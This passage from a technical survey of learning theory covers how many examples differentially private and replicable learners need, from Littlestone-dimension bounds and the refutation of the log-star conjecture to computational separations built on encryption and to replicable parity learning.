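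Point functions need only a short list of classifiers, even when the domain is all the whole numbers. The list can be drawn at random, with each classifier labeling each whole number 1 independently with probability 1/8. A classifier then correctly labels the one point that the target function labels 1 with probability 1/8. If it does, its expected error on the other points is at most 1/8, so by Markov's inequality its error is at most 1/4 with probability at least 1/2. Each classifier therefore has error at most 1/4 with probability at least 1/16, and a list of 22 contains such a classifier with probability above 75%. The representation dimension is therefore at most ln 22, or about 3.1.

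These classifiers are not point functions. A proper learner has to return a point function, and under pure privacy the number of examples it needs grows with the number of points. If all n examples are the special point j, only the point function for j is accurate, so a proper learner must return it with probability at least, say, 1/2. By pure privacy, it must then return that function with probability at least ½ · e^(−εn) on every other dataset of n examples. This holds for each of the N points, and the probabilities on any one dataset can add up to at most 1, so n ≥ ln(N/2)/ε. For a million points and ε = 0.1, that is more than 130 examples, and for infinitely many points proper learning is impossible. *Learning Privately with Labeled and Unlabeled Examples (2014)* reports that with approximate privacy, a constant number of examples is enough even for a proper learner. Point functions therefore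 separate pure from approximate privacy only for proper learners.

### Lines separate the two families

*Sample Complexity Bounds on Differentially Private Learning via Communication Complexity* (Feldman and Xiao, 2014) shows that pure privacy can require far more examples than approximate privacy, whatever learner is used. Its example is the class of lines y = ax + b in a finite plane, where the coordinates are integers modulo a prime p. This class has Littlestone dimension 2 for every p, yet learning it with pure privacy takes a number of examples proportional to log p. With approximate privacy, the number does not depend on p, because two points determine a line, so many blocks of data can yield the same line and the learner can choose it by vote.

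To prove the lower bound, Feldman and Xiao imagine that Alice holds a function from the class and Bob holds a point. Alice and Bob share random bits, and Alice may send Bob a single message from which he must work out the function's value at his point. The number of bits she needs equals the representation dimension, up to a constant factor. Given a short random list of classifiers, she can send the position of a good one. Conversely, each message Bob might receive defines a classifier, and these classifiers form a list.

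For point functions, Alice can send a hash of her special point, using only a constant number of bits. Lines require a longer message. There are p² lines, and a c-bit message leaves about p²/2^c of them possible. Any two lines share at most one point, so if far more than p lines remain, a random point on one of them could be almost anywhere in the plane, and Bob has little idea whether his point is on Alice's line. Feldman and Xiao show that Alice needs to send at least log₂ p − 7 bits if Bob may be wrong one time in five.

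We can combine these examples into a single class that has an approximately private learner but no purely private one. The domain is the disjoint union of the planes for all primes, and each function is a line in one of them. A learner that predicts 0 until it knows the line still makes at most two mistakes, since the first also identifies the plane, but the representation dimension is infinite.

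Any class that can be learned under pure privacy can also be learned under approximate privacy, because pure privacy is a special case of it. Feldman and Xiao proved that the representation dimension is at least of the order of the Littlestone dimension. Thresholds on 2^64 points therefore need on the order of 64 examples under pure privacy, although log*(2^64) is only 5.

| Class | VC dimension | Littlestone dimension | Approximately private or replicable learner | Purely private learner |
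|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point functions on the whole numbers | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes, if it need not be proper |
| Lines in the planes for all primes | 2 | 2 | Yes | No |
| Thresholds on the whole numbers | 1 | Infinite | No | No |

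## How many examples does private learning need?

For a class of Littlestone dimension d, the tournament between samples leads to a private learner, but the number of examples it needs is doubly exponential in d. The general lower bound is far smaller. A private learner needs at least order v examples, where v is the VC dimension, because every learner does. Alon and colleagues showed that it also needs at least order log* d, because the class contains thresholds. Two results from late 2026 settle the worst-case dependence on d. Order d log d examples are always enough, and some classes with a VC dimension of only 2 need that many.

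### From doubly exponential to d log d

In 2021, Badih Ghazi, Noah Golowich, Ravi Kumar and Pasin Manurangsi reduced the upper bound to about d⁶, with a learner that is also proper. Xin Lyu's *Private Learning of Littlestone Classes, Revisited* (2025) lowered it to about d⁵, according to Moran and Yan. In October 2026, Moran and Yan proved that

O((d log(d/(αεδ)) + log(1/β))/(αε))

examples are enough in the realizable setting. Here α is the permitted error, β is the failure probability, and the learner is (ε, δ)-private with ε at most 1. With the other parameters fixed, this is O(d log d). For d = 10, ignoring constants and smaller factors, the four bounds are about 10³⁰⁸, a million, 100,000 and 23. The agnostic setting adds about v/α² examples.

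A bound that depends only on the Littlestone dimension d cannot be much lower, because some classes also have VC dimension d, and even a non-private learner needs order d examples to learn them.

### Why the list of candidates matters

Moran and Yan's learner uses a variant of the exponential mechanism. The ordinary version picks from a list of candidate hypotheses that is the same for every dataset, and its error grows with the logarithm of the list's length. A finite list can't contain every hypothesis in an infinite class, and some classes have no short list of good substitutes. A learner can build a short list from the sample, but changing one record may then remove a candidate from it.

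Suppose the points are vectors in three-dimensional space, and the target function equals 1 on an unknown plane through the origin. There are infinitely many such planes, but the learner can keep only the vectors with label 1 and list every subspace of dimension at most 2 that some of them span. If 100 of these vectors lie on one line through the origin and a single vector u lies off it, the list contains the origin, that line, the line spanned by u, and the plane containing all 101 vectors.

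Let each candidate's score be the number of vectors it contains. The plane scores 101 and the line scores 100, so with ε = 1 the ordinary exponential mechanism returns the plane with probability 0.62. Without u, the plane would not be on the list of candidates. Returning the plane therefore reveals that somebody contributed a vector off the line, and the algorithm is private only if δ is at least 0.62.

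### A bonus for rank

Moran and Yan's *structural exponential mechanism* gives every candidate h a whole-number rank ρ(h) and adds a bonus for a high rank. If one record changes a score q_S(h) by at most 1, the mechanism picks h from the list with

Pr[A(S) = h] proportional to exp(ε(q_S(h) + λρ(h))/2), where λ = 1 + (2/ε) ln(8B/δ).

B limits how many vanishing candidates can have the same replacement on a neighbouring dataset. For subspaces, B is 1 and the rank is the *codimension*, the dimension of the whole space minus the subspace's dimension. In the example, the origin has rank 3, the lines have rank 2 and the plane has rank 1.

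With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, λ is about 33. The line's total is now about 166 and the plane's about 134, so the plane's probability falls to 1.25 × 10⁻⁷. The mechanism almost always returns the line, which contains every vector except u. If 60 vectors lay off the line instead of one, the plane's total would be 27 higher than the line's, and the mechanism would almost certainly return the plane. That would be safe, because the plane would stay on the list after the removal of any one record. An extra dimension raises the total only if it covers at least about 33 more vectors.

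The same comparison works for any dataset. Suppose a subspace V is on the list only because of one vector u. The other vectors in V span a subspace W with one dimension less. W is also on the list, its score is lower by 1, and its rank is higher by 1. The weight of V is therefore

e^(ε(1 − λ)/2) = δ/8

times the weight of W. Two different vanishing subspaces can't share the same W, because V is always the span of W and u. Adding up all the vanishing subspaces gives a total probability of at most δ/8.

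In general, a vanishing candidate's replacement may rank higher by any t ≥ 1. Moran and Yan require that the two scores differ by at most 1, and that each replacement serves at most B^t candidates for each t. Each of these candidates has at most (δ/8B)^t times the replacement's weight, so together they have at most (δ/8)^t times that weight. Summed over all t, this is little more than δ/8 times the replacement's weight. The replacement may be on only the neighbouring dataset's list, so the proof also compares the total weights of the two lists, which differ by a factor below 2. The vanishing outputs together then have probability at most δ/2. The remaining outputs are on both lists, and their probabilities change by a factor of at most about e^ε, as in the ordinary mechanism. The other half of δ covers the effect of the vanishing outputs on the total weight.

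The bonus costs some accuracy, because the mechanism may prefer a candidate with a high rank to one with a higher score. For vectors that span r dimensions, the number it misses is at most

(2/ε)(r ln(16/δ) + r ln(em/r) + ln(1/γ))

with probability at least 1 − γ, where m is the number of vectors. With 10,000 vectors in a plane and the same ε and δ, it misses at most 114 of them with probability 99%. It makes no errors on points with label 0, because every candidate lies inside the target subspace.

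For subspaces of dimension at most d, this gives a proper learner that needs O((d log(1/(αεδ)) + log(1/β))/(αε)) examples, however many dimensions the whole space has. Earlier private algorithms by Haim Kaplan and colleagues, from 2025, need a number of examples quadratic in d but run efficiently. Moran and Yan make no claim about computing time. If a consistent system of linear equations in d variables has on the order of d equations, the same method can privately find a solution that satisfies all but a small fraction of them.

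### Rank in a general class

A general class has no codimension, so Moran and Yan define an abstract rank using an idea from Shelah's model theory. A function has a high rank if, for any choice of a few points, the functions in the class that agree with it at those points have a large Littlestone dimension. For rank at least r, this dimension must be at least r for any d + 1 − r points, and the corresponding conditions must hold for every smaller rank.

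For point functions on an infinite domain, d = 1. The function that is 0 everywhere has rank 1, because fixing one of its labels still leaves infinitely many point functions, which have Littlestone dimension 1. A point function has rank 0, because fixing its single label of 1 leaves only that function. The learner's list then consists of the zero function and the point functions for points in the sample. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the bonus is about 37, so the learner rarely returns a point function unless it correctly labels about 37 more examples than the zero function does. The vote-counting rule had a similar threshold of about 30 votes.

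In every class, the ranks run from 0 to d, and a list for n ≥ d examples has at most

2(2(d + 1))^d · (en/d)^d

candidates. Its logarithm is of order d log n. The proof shows that B can be 4(d + 1), and this is the source of the extra log d that subspaces avoid. (Moran and Yan derived the algorithms and proofs in interaction with ChatGPT.)

The constants are moderate. For d = 3, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, about 3,700 examples ensure that the learner errs on at most 5% of its sample with probability above 97%. Keeping the error on new data to at most 10% may take somewhat more examples, but still far fewer than the tournament requires for the same d.

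### The log-star conjecture

Many classes can be learned privately with far fewer than d log d examples. For thresholds on N points, d is about log₂ N, but Edith Cohen and colleagues showed in 2023 that about log* N examples are enough. Half-spaces on a finite grid behave similarly. Yan (2025), in *An Õptimal Differentially Private Learner for Concept Classes with VC Dimension 1*, called it natural to conjecture that private learning in general depends on d only through log* d, which would make the number of examples at most a polynomial in v and log* d.

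Yan proved this for every class with v = 1. After a suitable relabelling, the points of such a class form a tree, and each function equals 1 exactly on the path from some node to the root. For thresholds, the tree is a single path. Yan's learner proceeds as follows:

1. Split the data into blocks, and find the points that must have label 1 according to each block. For every block, these points form the upper part of the target's path, so the blocks differ only in how far down they reach.
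2. Privately choose a depth near the median of these depths. The tree has at most about 2^d levels, so this takes about log* d blocks.
3. At that depth, only one node is on the target's path, and many blocks contain it. Choose it with a private counting rule.

The result is a private learner that needs about log* d/(αε) examples, up to powers of logarithms of the other parameters.

*Invited Open Problem* (Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia, 2026) asked whether private PAC learning is much harder than ordinary PAC learning. In practice every class H is finite, so order log|H| examples are enough for a private learner. But v can be much smaller than log|H|, and nobody had shown the gap was unavoidable. According to Moran and Yan, the paper also asked explicitly whether a number of examples polynomial in v and log* d is enough.

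Stemmer and Tsfadia (2026), in *Refuting the Log-Star Conjecture for Private Learning*, showed that a number of examples polynomial in v and log* L is not always enough. For every L ≥ 4, they constructed a class with VC dimension v = 2 and Littlestone dimension L. Any private learner for this class, even an improper one, needs at least order L log L examples to achieve error at most 1/10 with failure probability at most 1/10, when ε = 1, δ = n^(−1.1) and n is the sample size. This also rules out a polynomial in v and log L, and it shows that Moran and Yan's bound is the best possible in terms of v and d together, up to constants, even when v = 2.

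### Lines on a sequence of sheets

Stemmer and Tsfadia's construction starts from lines in a plane, which are easy to learn privately. One sheet of paper has an unknown line on it, and a second sheet has the same line shifted up by an unknown amount. An input on the second sheet is a point with a claimed shift, and its label is 1 only if the point is on that sheet's line and the claimed shift is correct. If (2, 5) is a positive example on the first sheet, and (4, 12) with a claimed shift of 3 is a positive example on the second, then the shift is 3 and (4, 9) is on the first line. The first line is therefore y = 2x + 1, and the second is y = 2x + 4.

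This construction extends to a long sequence of sheets, where each input also lists the shifts of all the sheets up to its own. If three inputs can all be positive, then positive labels on the one from the highest sheet and one of the others determine the shifts and two points on the line, so the third must also be positive. No three inputs can have every combination of labels, so the VC dimension stays at 2. But the lines on earlier sheets give no information about the next shift, so an adversary can force a new mistake on each sheet, and the Littlestone dimension grows with the number of sheets.

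This class is still easy to learn privately. The list on each example allows the learner to move its point to the first sheet, where all the examples can vote on the line. Stemmer and Tsfadia prevent this by hiding which sheets the data come from. They use a huge collection of sheets, each named after a set of words, and draw the data from a secret nested sequence

F₁ ⊂ F₂ ⊂ ... ⊂ F_m, where m = L − 2.

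The learner can now use an example's list to move the example's point only to sheets whose sets of words are contained in the original sheet's set. If the original sheet's set contains the words u and v, the learner can move the point to the sheet {u} or the sheet {v}, but it can't tell which of them belongs to the secret sequence. So the learner no longer has a known sheet on which to collect the examples' votes.

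### Where privacy enters

One task is to name any word in the last set, F_m. A non-private learner needs only one example, because all the words on that example's sheet are in F_m. The task is hard for a private learner because every example that helps comes from a sheet that few other examples share.

On average, half of the n examples are blanks and the rest are spread evenly over the m sheets, so each sheet supplies about n/(2m) examples. If we replace the examples from one sheet F_j with blanks, even somebody who knew all the other sheets would have r = (m + 1)⁴ equally likely choices for F_j, each adding different words to F_(j−1). On the altered data, an algorithm therefore outputs a word that first appears in F_j with probability at most 1/r.

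Putting back the N_j examples from that sheet multiplies this probability by at most e^(N_j) when ε = 1, and adds a term for δ. Every word in F_m first appears on one of the m sheets, so we can add up the bounds. If a private algorithm names a word in F_m with probability at least 4/5, then

4/5 ≤ mμ/r + mδ(μ − 1)/(e − 1), where μ = (1 + (e − 1)/(2m))^n.

Here μ is the average of e^(N_j). If n is at most m/4 and δ is at most 1/n, the right-hand side is below 0.68, a contradiction, so n must be at least of order m. If δ is n^(−1.1), the δ term is smaller, so μ must grow like a power of m and n must be at least of order m log m. For L = 102 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the inequality requires more than 1,100 examples, although the VC dimension is 2 and log* L is 4.

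It remains to turn an accurate classifier into a word in F_m. Stemmer and Tsfadia give each sheet D a secret key that affects the lines only on sheets disjoint from D. For every sheet D, they replace its key with many other values and check whether the classifier's accuracy gives away the real one:

- If D is disjoint from F_m, changing its key changes the lines on all the sheets in the sequence. The classifier is then accurate only with the real key, which rules out D.
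- If D is F_m itself, its key has no effect on any sheet in the sequence. The training data contain no trace of the key, so the test rules out F_m with probability below 1%.

The surviving sheets therefore include F_m and very probably all share a word with it. Each sheet consists of all the words with certain letters in certain positions, and combining the letters fixed in the surviving sheets gives a word in F_m. The test uses only the classifier, plus lines and keys drawn independently of the sequence, so the whole procedure is as private as the learner.

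These classes are enormous. A related construction gives classes with VC dimension 2 for which a private learner needs order log log log|H| examples. This partly answers the question about finite classes, since the number of examples needed can grow without limit while the VC dimension stays at 2. But it grows very slowly. There are 2^(2^64) ways to label all 64-bit numbers, and the triple logarithm of that number, in base 2, is only 6. Private learning might still be only slightly harder than ordinary learning for every class a computer could use.

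### Adding up independent problems

Before the refutation, Dharangutte and Sanyal (2026), in *New Lower Bounds for Private PAC Learning*, had already shown that v and d do not determine the private cost of a class. They compared two classes that have the same VC dimension v and the same Littlestone dimension d:

- In the *product* class, the domain consists of v separate scales with about 2^(d/v) points each, and every function has an independent threshold on each scale.
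- In the *union* class, a function is either an arbitrary labelling of v special points or a single threshold on a scale of 2^d − 1 points.

A learner for the product class has to solve v threshold problems at once, so it needs about v log*(d/v) examples. A learner for the union class can find one candidate of each kind and privately choose between them, so about v + log* d examples are enough. If v is about log* d, these bounds are roughly v² and 2v, up to logarithmic factors.

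Stemmer and Tsfadia's result shows a much larger difference. Their class and the product of two thresholds can both have VC dimension 2 and Littlestone dimension L. Their class needs order L log L examples, while the product needs only about log* L, apart from powers of log(1/δ).

Dharangutte and Sanyal define the *independent class packing* (ICP) parameter to measure how sample requirements add up. A class H packs the classes G₁, ..., G_k if they fit on disjoint parts of its domain and, for every choice of one function from each, some function in H agrees with all of them. Given a collection of classes, the ICP is the largest sum of private sample complexities over classes from the collection that H packs. Any private learner for H needs at least order ICP/(αε) examples.

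The proof combines small hard datasets, one for each packed class, into one large dataset. If we fix every small dataset except the one for G_i, a private learner for H gives a private learner for G_i, because changing one record in the small dataset changes one record in the large one. If each small dataset has too few examples for its class, the learner errs on a constant fraction of each, and therefore on a constant fraction of the large dataset.

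Boxes illustrate this. The points form a d-dimensional grid with N values in each coordinate, so d is now the number of coordinates. Each function equals 1 inside a box with sides parallel to the axes and 0 outside it. The grid lines along the axes from the corner (1, ..., 1) give d separate rows of N − 1 points, excluding the corner. A box that starts at the corner can extend any distance along each axis, so it cuts every row at an independently chosen place. In the plane with N = 10, the box from (1, 1) to (4, 7) contains the first three points of the horizontal row and the first six of the vertical one.

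Boxes therefore contain d threshold classes, each of which requires on the order of log* N examples. The lower bound for boxes was previously d + log* N and is now d log* N, which matches the best upper bound up to logarithmic factors. With d = 100 coordinates and N = 2^64, the lower bound rises from about 105 to about 500, ignoring constants. For half-spaces on the same grid, the lower bound is also d log* N, but the best upper bound is about d^2.5 · log* N.

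A packing argument that uses lines instead of thresholds gives a lower bound of order d log(1/δ) on the number of examples needed to privately learn subspaces of dimension at most d, if the underlying field is large enough. Moran and Yan's learner for subspaces therefore has the best possible dependence on δ as well as on d.

### What this gives for replicable learning

Moran and Yan do not discuss replicability, but their bound has a consequence for it. Converting a private learner with n examples into a replicable one takes about n²/ρ² examples, provided that δ is below a suitable power of 1/n. Their bound depends on δ only through its logarithm, so meeting this condition is cheap. Any class of Littlestone dimension d therefore has a ρ-replicable learner in the realizable setting that needs about

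d²/(α²ρ²)

examples, up to logarithmic factors, if the learner has finitely many possible outputs. A finite domain is enough to guarantee this.

For lines in a finite plane with p² points, this number does not grow with p, while the replicable learner for finite classes needs about log² p/α examples. The learner for finite classes is still better when log|H| is close to d, because its sample size depends on 1/α instead of 1/α².

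Stemmer and Tsfadia's lower bound also applies to replicable learners. Voting with about log L blocks turns a replicable learner into a private one with δ small enough for the bound to apply, so a replicable learner for their class needs at least order L examples. The number needed is therefore between L and L², ignoring logarithmic factors and fixing α and ρ.

### The missing dimension

The VC dimension determines the number of examples for ordinary PAC learning, and the representation dimension does so for pure privacy. No known parameter does the same for approximate privacy. The general bounds are v + log* d and d log d, and some classes come close to each bound.

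The ICP is a candidate, but its value depends on the choice of collection. If the collection contains only classes of VC dimension 1, Dharangutte and Sanyal show that the ICP is at most about v log*(d/v). For Stemmer and Tsfadia's class, this bound is about log* L, far below the L log L examples that private learning needs, so packing such simple classes can't explain why their class is hard. If the collection contains H itself, the ICP is at least the number of examples needed to learn H privately, but the definition becomes circular. Dharangutte and Sanyal prove a matching upper bound, up to logarithmic factors, when the packed classes also cover the whole domain and the labels reveal each packed function directly, as in the product class. It is not known whether some fixed collection of simple classes works for every H.

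## Do the equivalences hold when computing time is limited?

The equivalences do not hold in general when computing time is limited. The conversions so far had to use a reasonable number of examples, but they could take any amount of time. An algorithm is *efficient* if its running time is at most polynomial in the length of its input and in quantities such as 1/α and 1/ρ. Most of the conversions turn an efficient algorithm into another efficient one. Voting only runs a replicable algorithm many times and counts the results, and subsampling only ignores some records. Bun and colleagues point out that the one exception is correlated sampling, in which each laboratory goes down a shared list of random outputs until it accepts one.

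On average, a laboratory has to examine as many entries as there are possible outputs, which is about 10³⁰ if the outputs are strings of 100 bits. For each entry, the laboratory also needs the probability that its algorithm returns that output. Running the algorithm doesn't help estimate this probability when it is tiny.

### Encryptions of an unknown bit

Bun and colleagues describe a task that has an efficient private algorithm but, if certain encryption schemes are secure, no efficient replicable one. Under that assumption, no method of converting private algorithms into replicable ones can always preserve efficiency.

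In *public-key encryption*, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. Encryption is randomised, so each bit has many encryptions, or *ciphertexts*. The task requires a scheme that is also *re-randomisable*, meaning that anyone can turn a ciphertext into a fresh random ciphertext of the same bit without knowing the bit.

Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali published such a scheme in 1982. The public key consists of N, the product of two secret primes, and a number x that is not a square modulo either prime. An encryption of 0 is u² modulo N for a random u, and an encryption of 1 is x · u² modulo N. If N = 7 · 11 = 77, x = 6 and u = 5, the ciphertext is 25 for 0 and 73 for 1. Multiplying a ciphertext by a random square modulo N re-randomises it. For example, 4 · 25 modulo 77 is 23, another encryption of 0. The scheme is secure if,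 for large N, no efficient algorithm can tell the two kinds of ciphertext apart without the primes.

In the task, every record is an encryption of the same unknown bit, and the algorithm must output any encryption of that bit. With unlimited time, a replicable algorithm could decrypt one record and return a fixed ciphertext for its bit. The efficient private algorithm never finds out the bit:

1. Discard any record that is not a valid ciphertext.
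2. Add 1/ε encryptions of 0 and 1/ε encryptions of 1.
3. Pick one of the ciphertexts at random, re-randomise it and return the result.

Because the algorithm re-randomises its output, the data affect only the probability that the output encrypts 1 rather than 0. Changing one record changes the number of ciphertexts of either kind by at most 1, and there are always at least k = 1/ε of each. The probability of any output therefore changes by a factor of at most (k + 1)/k, which is below e^ε, so the algorithm satisfies pure differential privacy. With ε = 0.1 and 1,000 records, it returns an encryption of the wrong bit with probability 10/1,020, or about 1%.

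(For the Goldwasser–Micali scheme, Bun and colleagues test validity by checking that a record has no factor in common with N. This is not quite enough. Of the 60 numbers below 77 that pass, 30 are squares modulo only one of the primes and encrypt neither bit. Another quick calculation, the Jacobi symbol, identifies them without the primes.)

This algorithm returns a new ciphertext on every sample. Suppose somebody had an efficient replicable algorithm B for the same task. An eavesdropper who intercepts a ciphertext c could then use B to read it:

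1. Encrypt 0 with the public key, re-randomise the result many times, and run B on this sample.
2. Re-randomise c equally many times, and run B on this second sample with the same random bits.
3. If the two outputs are identical, guess that c encrypts 0. Otherwise, guess 1.

If c encrypts 0, both samples come from the same distribution, so the outputs differ with probability at most ρ. If c encrypts 1, two correct outputs would encrypt different bits, so the outputs can be identical only if one of the runs fails, which happens with probability at most 2β. With ρ = 0.1 and β = 0.01, the eavesdropper is right at least 90% of the time when the bit is 0 and at least 98% of the time when it is 1. No efficient eavesdropper can do noticeably better than a coin flip against a secure scheme, so B cannot exist.

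### Why some cryptography is necessary

A *one-way function* is easy to compute, but given a typical output, no efficient algorithm can find an input that produces it. Multiplying two large primes is a well-known candidate. Bun and colleagues prove that if one-way functions do not exist, correlated sampling is efficient, up to a small error, for the output distributions of all efficient algorithms.

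Once its data are fixed, a randomised algorithm is a function C from random bits to outputs. Suppose C has 2^100 equally likely outputs. The laboratories use their shared bits to choose a hash function H, which sends each output to one of 2^110 slots. They also use the shared bits to choose a random sequence of slots. For each slot in turn, a laboratory tries to invert the combined function by finding random bits r for which H(C(r)) is that slot. It returns C(r) the first time it succeeds.

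About one slot in 1,000 contains an output of C, so about 1,000 attempts are enough. Two outputs rarely share a slot, so the laboratories agree unless the first slot that works for either of them contains an output only one of them can return. When the outputs are not equally likely, the laboratories first pick a probability level at random, then use a second hash function to check whether the output they find belongs to that level.

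It follows that a task with finitely many possible outputs can have an efficient private algorithm but no efficient replicable one only if one-way functions exist. Proving without assumptions that such a task exists would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP, because one-way functions can exist only if P ≠ NP.

One-way functions are necessary for the separation, but whether they are enough was still open in May 2026. Secure public-key encryption requires one-way functions, but nobody knows whether it can be built from them alone. One-way functions are enough for encryption with a shared secret key, but the eavesdropper above needs a public key to make her own encryption of 0. *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) describes the separation as following from one-way functions alone, but the proof uses re-randomisable public-key encryption.

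### Statistical queries

Bun and colleagues built the ciphertext task to separate privacy from replicability. For more ordinary tasks, the statistical query model is the largest known source of efficient replicable algorithms, because random rounding makes any efficient statistical query algorithm replicable with polynomial overhead.

The reverse does not hold, but for several years the evidence for this was weak. It came from the heavy-hitters problem, for which Impagliazzo and colleagues proved a lower bound of log|X|/log(1/τ) queries of tolerance τ, where X is the set of possible values. With 2^64 possible values and a tolerance of 0.01, the bound is only about ten queries, which any computer can manage, so the example separates the two models in the number of queries but not in computing time.

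A parity function indicates whether a fixed subset of d input bits contains an odd number of 1s. Parity functions are a much harder test because no efficient statistical query algorithm can learn them, which Michael Kearns proved. If the inputs are uniformly random, any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of them, so the average of a query is within the tolerance τ of the same value for all but at most 1/(4τ²) parity functions. With a tolerance of 0.001 and 100 input bits, an answer may therefore rule out only 250,000 of about 10³⁰ candidates.

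Learning parity functions is much easier when the learner sees individual examples. Each labelled example gives a linear equation modulo 2. Its d unknowns indicate which bits are in the subset, and Gaussian elimination solves such equations quickly. If the inputs are uniformly random, slightly more than d examples almost always leave only one solution, in which case two laboratories agree. Efficient purely private learners for parity functions have also existed for years. The open question was whether an efficient learner could be replicable for every distribution of inputs.

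### Why Gaussian elimination is not replicable

*Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications*, by Noivirt, Sorrell and Tsfadia, answers this question. It begins with a distribution on which Gaussian elimination fails. Let V be a subspace of the inputs, meaning that the sum modulo 2 of any two vectors in V is also in V, and let u be a vector outside V. Each of m examples is u with probability 1/m, and otherwise a random vector from V.

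A sample misses u with probability (1 − 1/m)^m, or about 37%, so u appears in about 63% of samples. A sample determines the label of u only if it contains u. About 47% of the time, one laboratory's sample contains u and the other's does not, so the two laboratories have different sets of solutions to choose from.

A different sample size would help with this distribution, but Noivirt and colleagues also construct a single distribution that is bad for every sample size up to 2^(√d − 1). For d = 100, the construction divides the 100 inputs that contain a single 1 into ten blocks of ten. Every input in block j has probability 1/(10 · 2^j), and the all-zero input has the remaining probability. With 320 examples, each input in the fifth block has probability 1/320 and appears in about 63% of samples. Two samples contain exactly the same inputs from that block only about 0.2% of the time. With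 twice as many examples, the same happens in the sixth block, so choosing the sample size at random doesn't help either.

### Groups of independent vectors

The remedy is to ignore directions that only a few examples support. Noivirt and colleagues do this with the *stable partition*, a procedure from Haim Kaplan and colleagues' work on private linear algebra:

1. Go through the vectors in order, and put each one in the first group unless it is a sum of vectors already there.
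2. Form a second group from the leftover vectors in the same way, and continue until no vectors are left.
3. For each subspace, count the groups that span it.
4. With the shared bits, choose a cut-off at random between 0 and T, and discard every subspace with a count below it.
5. Return the largest remaining subspace.

Suppose V is a plane and a sample contains u once, along with 999 non-zero vectors spread evenly over V. The first group contains u and two vectors from V, so it spans a three-dimensional space. Nearly all the later groups contain two vectors from V and span V. The three-dimensional space therefore has a count of 1, and V has a count of almost 500. In a sample without u, the three-dimensional space has a count of 0 and V has about the same count. If T is 100, the two laboratories return different subspaces only when the cut-off is at most 1, which happens with probability 1%.

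Replacing one vector changes each count by at most 1. Noivirt and colleagues show that the counts for two independent samples of m vectors very probably differ by at most order √m, for all subspaces at once. Each group spans a subspace that contains the span of the next group, so a sample produces at most d different subspaces. The cut-off is therefore unlikely to fall between corresponding counts from the two samples if T is of order d√m/ρ.

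Discarding subspaces also loses some vectors. At most d larger subspaces are missing, each with fewer than T groups of at most d vectors, so at most d²T vectors are lost. For this to be at most a fraction α of the sample, the sample size m must be of order d⁶/(α²ρ²), up to a logarithm.

To learn a parity function, the learner treats each example as a vector of d + 1 bits, with the label as the last bit. Two runs usually find the same subspace, so the same parity functions fit it in both, and the shared bits select one of them. If the labels contradict each other, the subspace may contain the all-zero input with label 1, which no parity function fits, and the learner then reports failure.

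The proof would require more than 10¹⁵ examples for 20-bit inputs with α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05. Noivirt and colleagues tested the method on such inputs with at most 1,000 examples and a correspondingly smaller range of cut-offs. In 100 pairs of runs on a distribution with many rare inputs, Gaussian elimination returned the same parity function 20% to 30% of the time, but it was almost always right on new data. The replicable learner returned the same function about 90% of the time at the larger sample sizes, and its accuracy with 1,000 examples was about 88%.

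This is the first class that has an efficient replicable learner for every distribution but no efficient statistical query learner. Kalavasis and colleagues had earlier given a replicable learner for the class for distributions with a simple structure. Its running time grows exponentially in the depth of a decision tree that computes the input probabilities.

However, the parity learner cannot tolerate random errors in the labels, as statistical query algorithms can. If random errors flipped 10% of the labels, it would almost always report failure, which is replicable but useless. Learning parity functions in the agnostic setting is NP-hard, and cryptographers conjecture that random errors alone make the problem intractable.

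### Conversions to and from pure privacy

Some classes, such as the class of lines in the finite planes of every prime order, have a replicable learner but no purely private one. Noivirt and colleagues therefore consider only classes with an efficient purely private learner. Parity functions are one such class, and they show that even here, converting a replicable learner into a purely private one must lose something.

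The replicable parity learner needs about

d⁶/(α²ρ²) + log(1/β)/α

examples, ignoring smaller factors, where β is the failure probability. Reducing β from 1% to one in a million adds only about 9/α examples, up to a constant, whatever d is. The known efficient purely private learner needs about d log(1/β)/(εα) examples, so the same reduction costs d times as much.

Kristian Georgiev and Samuel Hopkins proved in 2022 that, unless RP = NP, no efficient purely private learner can succeed with order log(1/β)/(εα) examples for every β. (RP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which some efficient randomised algorithm never wrongly answers "yes" and, when the correct answer is "yes", gives it at least half the time. Most researchers believe that RP is smaller than NP.) So if RP ≠ NP, no efficient general conversion from replicability to pure privacy preserves how the sample size depends on β.

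In the other direction, Kalavasis and colleagues convert any efficient purely private PAC learner into a replicable one. The number of examples stays polynomial, but the running time can be exponential in the representation dimension. This dimension is the logarithm of the length of the list of classifiers that characterises pure privacy. Two laboratories that run a purely private learner many times on the same made-up dataset with the same random bits get identical lists, and can then use a replicable learner for finite classes to choose an accurate classifier from the list.

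This approach depends on PAC learning, where the laboratories can test a classifier on labelled data. The private algorithm for the ciphertext task is also purely private, and a short list of its outputs would contain encryptions of both bits. But without the secret key, the laboratories cannot efficiently test which ciphertexts on the list are correct.

### Online learning

A class has an approximately private learner exactly when it has an online learner, but the proofs of this equivalence do not show how to convert either kind of learner into the other efficiently. Alon and colleagues' proof does not construct an online learner from the private one.

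Gonen, Hazan and Moran (2019), in *Private Learning Implies Online Learning*, convert a purely private learner directly into an online learner. Let m₀ be the number of examples that a learner with ε = 0.1 needs for an error of at most 1/4 with probability at least 1/2. They run this learner repeatedly on m₀ copies of one made-up record to get a list of classifiers. Each run has probability at least ½ · e^(−0.1m₀) of giving a classifier that is right on at least three quarters of the adversary's sequence, so a long enough list very probably contains one.

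The online learner gives every classifier on the list a weight and lowers the weight of those that make mistakes. In each round it predicts with a classifier chosen with probability proportional to its weight. An adversary could work out the list from the predictions, so Gonen and colleagues prepare a separate copy of the learner for each round. This learner is right somewhat more than half the time, and *boosting*, a standard way to combine weak learners into a strong one, reduces the expected number of mistakes in T rounds to order m₀ log T.

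The conversion is efficient only if m₀ is small. When m₀ = 20, a list of 40 classifiers contains a good one with probability at least 15/16, but when m₀ = 200, the list needs about 2.7 billion classifiers for the same guarantee.

Bun (2020), in *A Computational Separation between Private Learning and Online Learning*, proved that if one-way functions exist, no method can efficiently convert every purely private learner into an online learner. The proof uses a class of functions that Avrim Blum introduced in 1990. Each function labels a very long sequence of strings. Given one string in the sequence, any later string and its label are easy to compute, but earlier ones are hard to compute.

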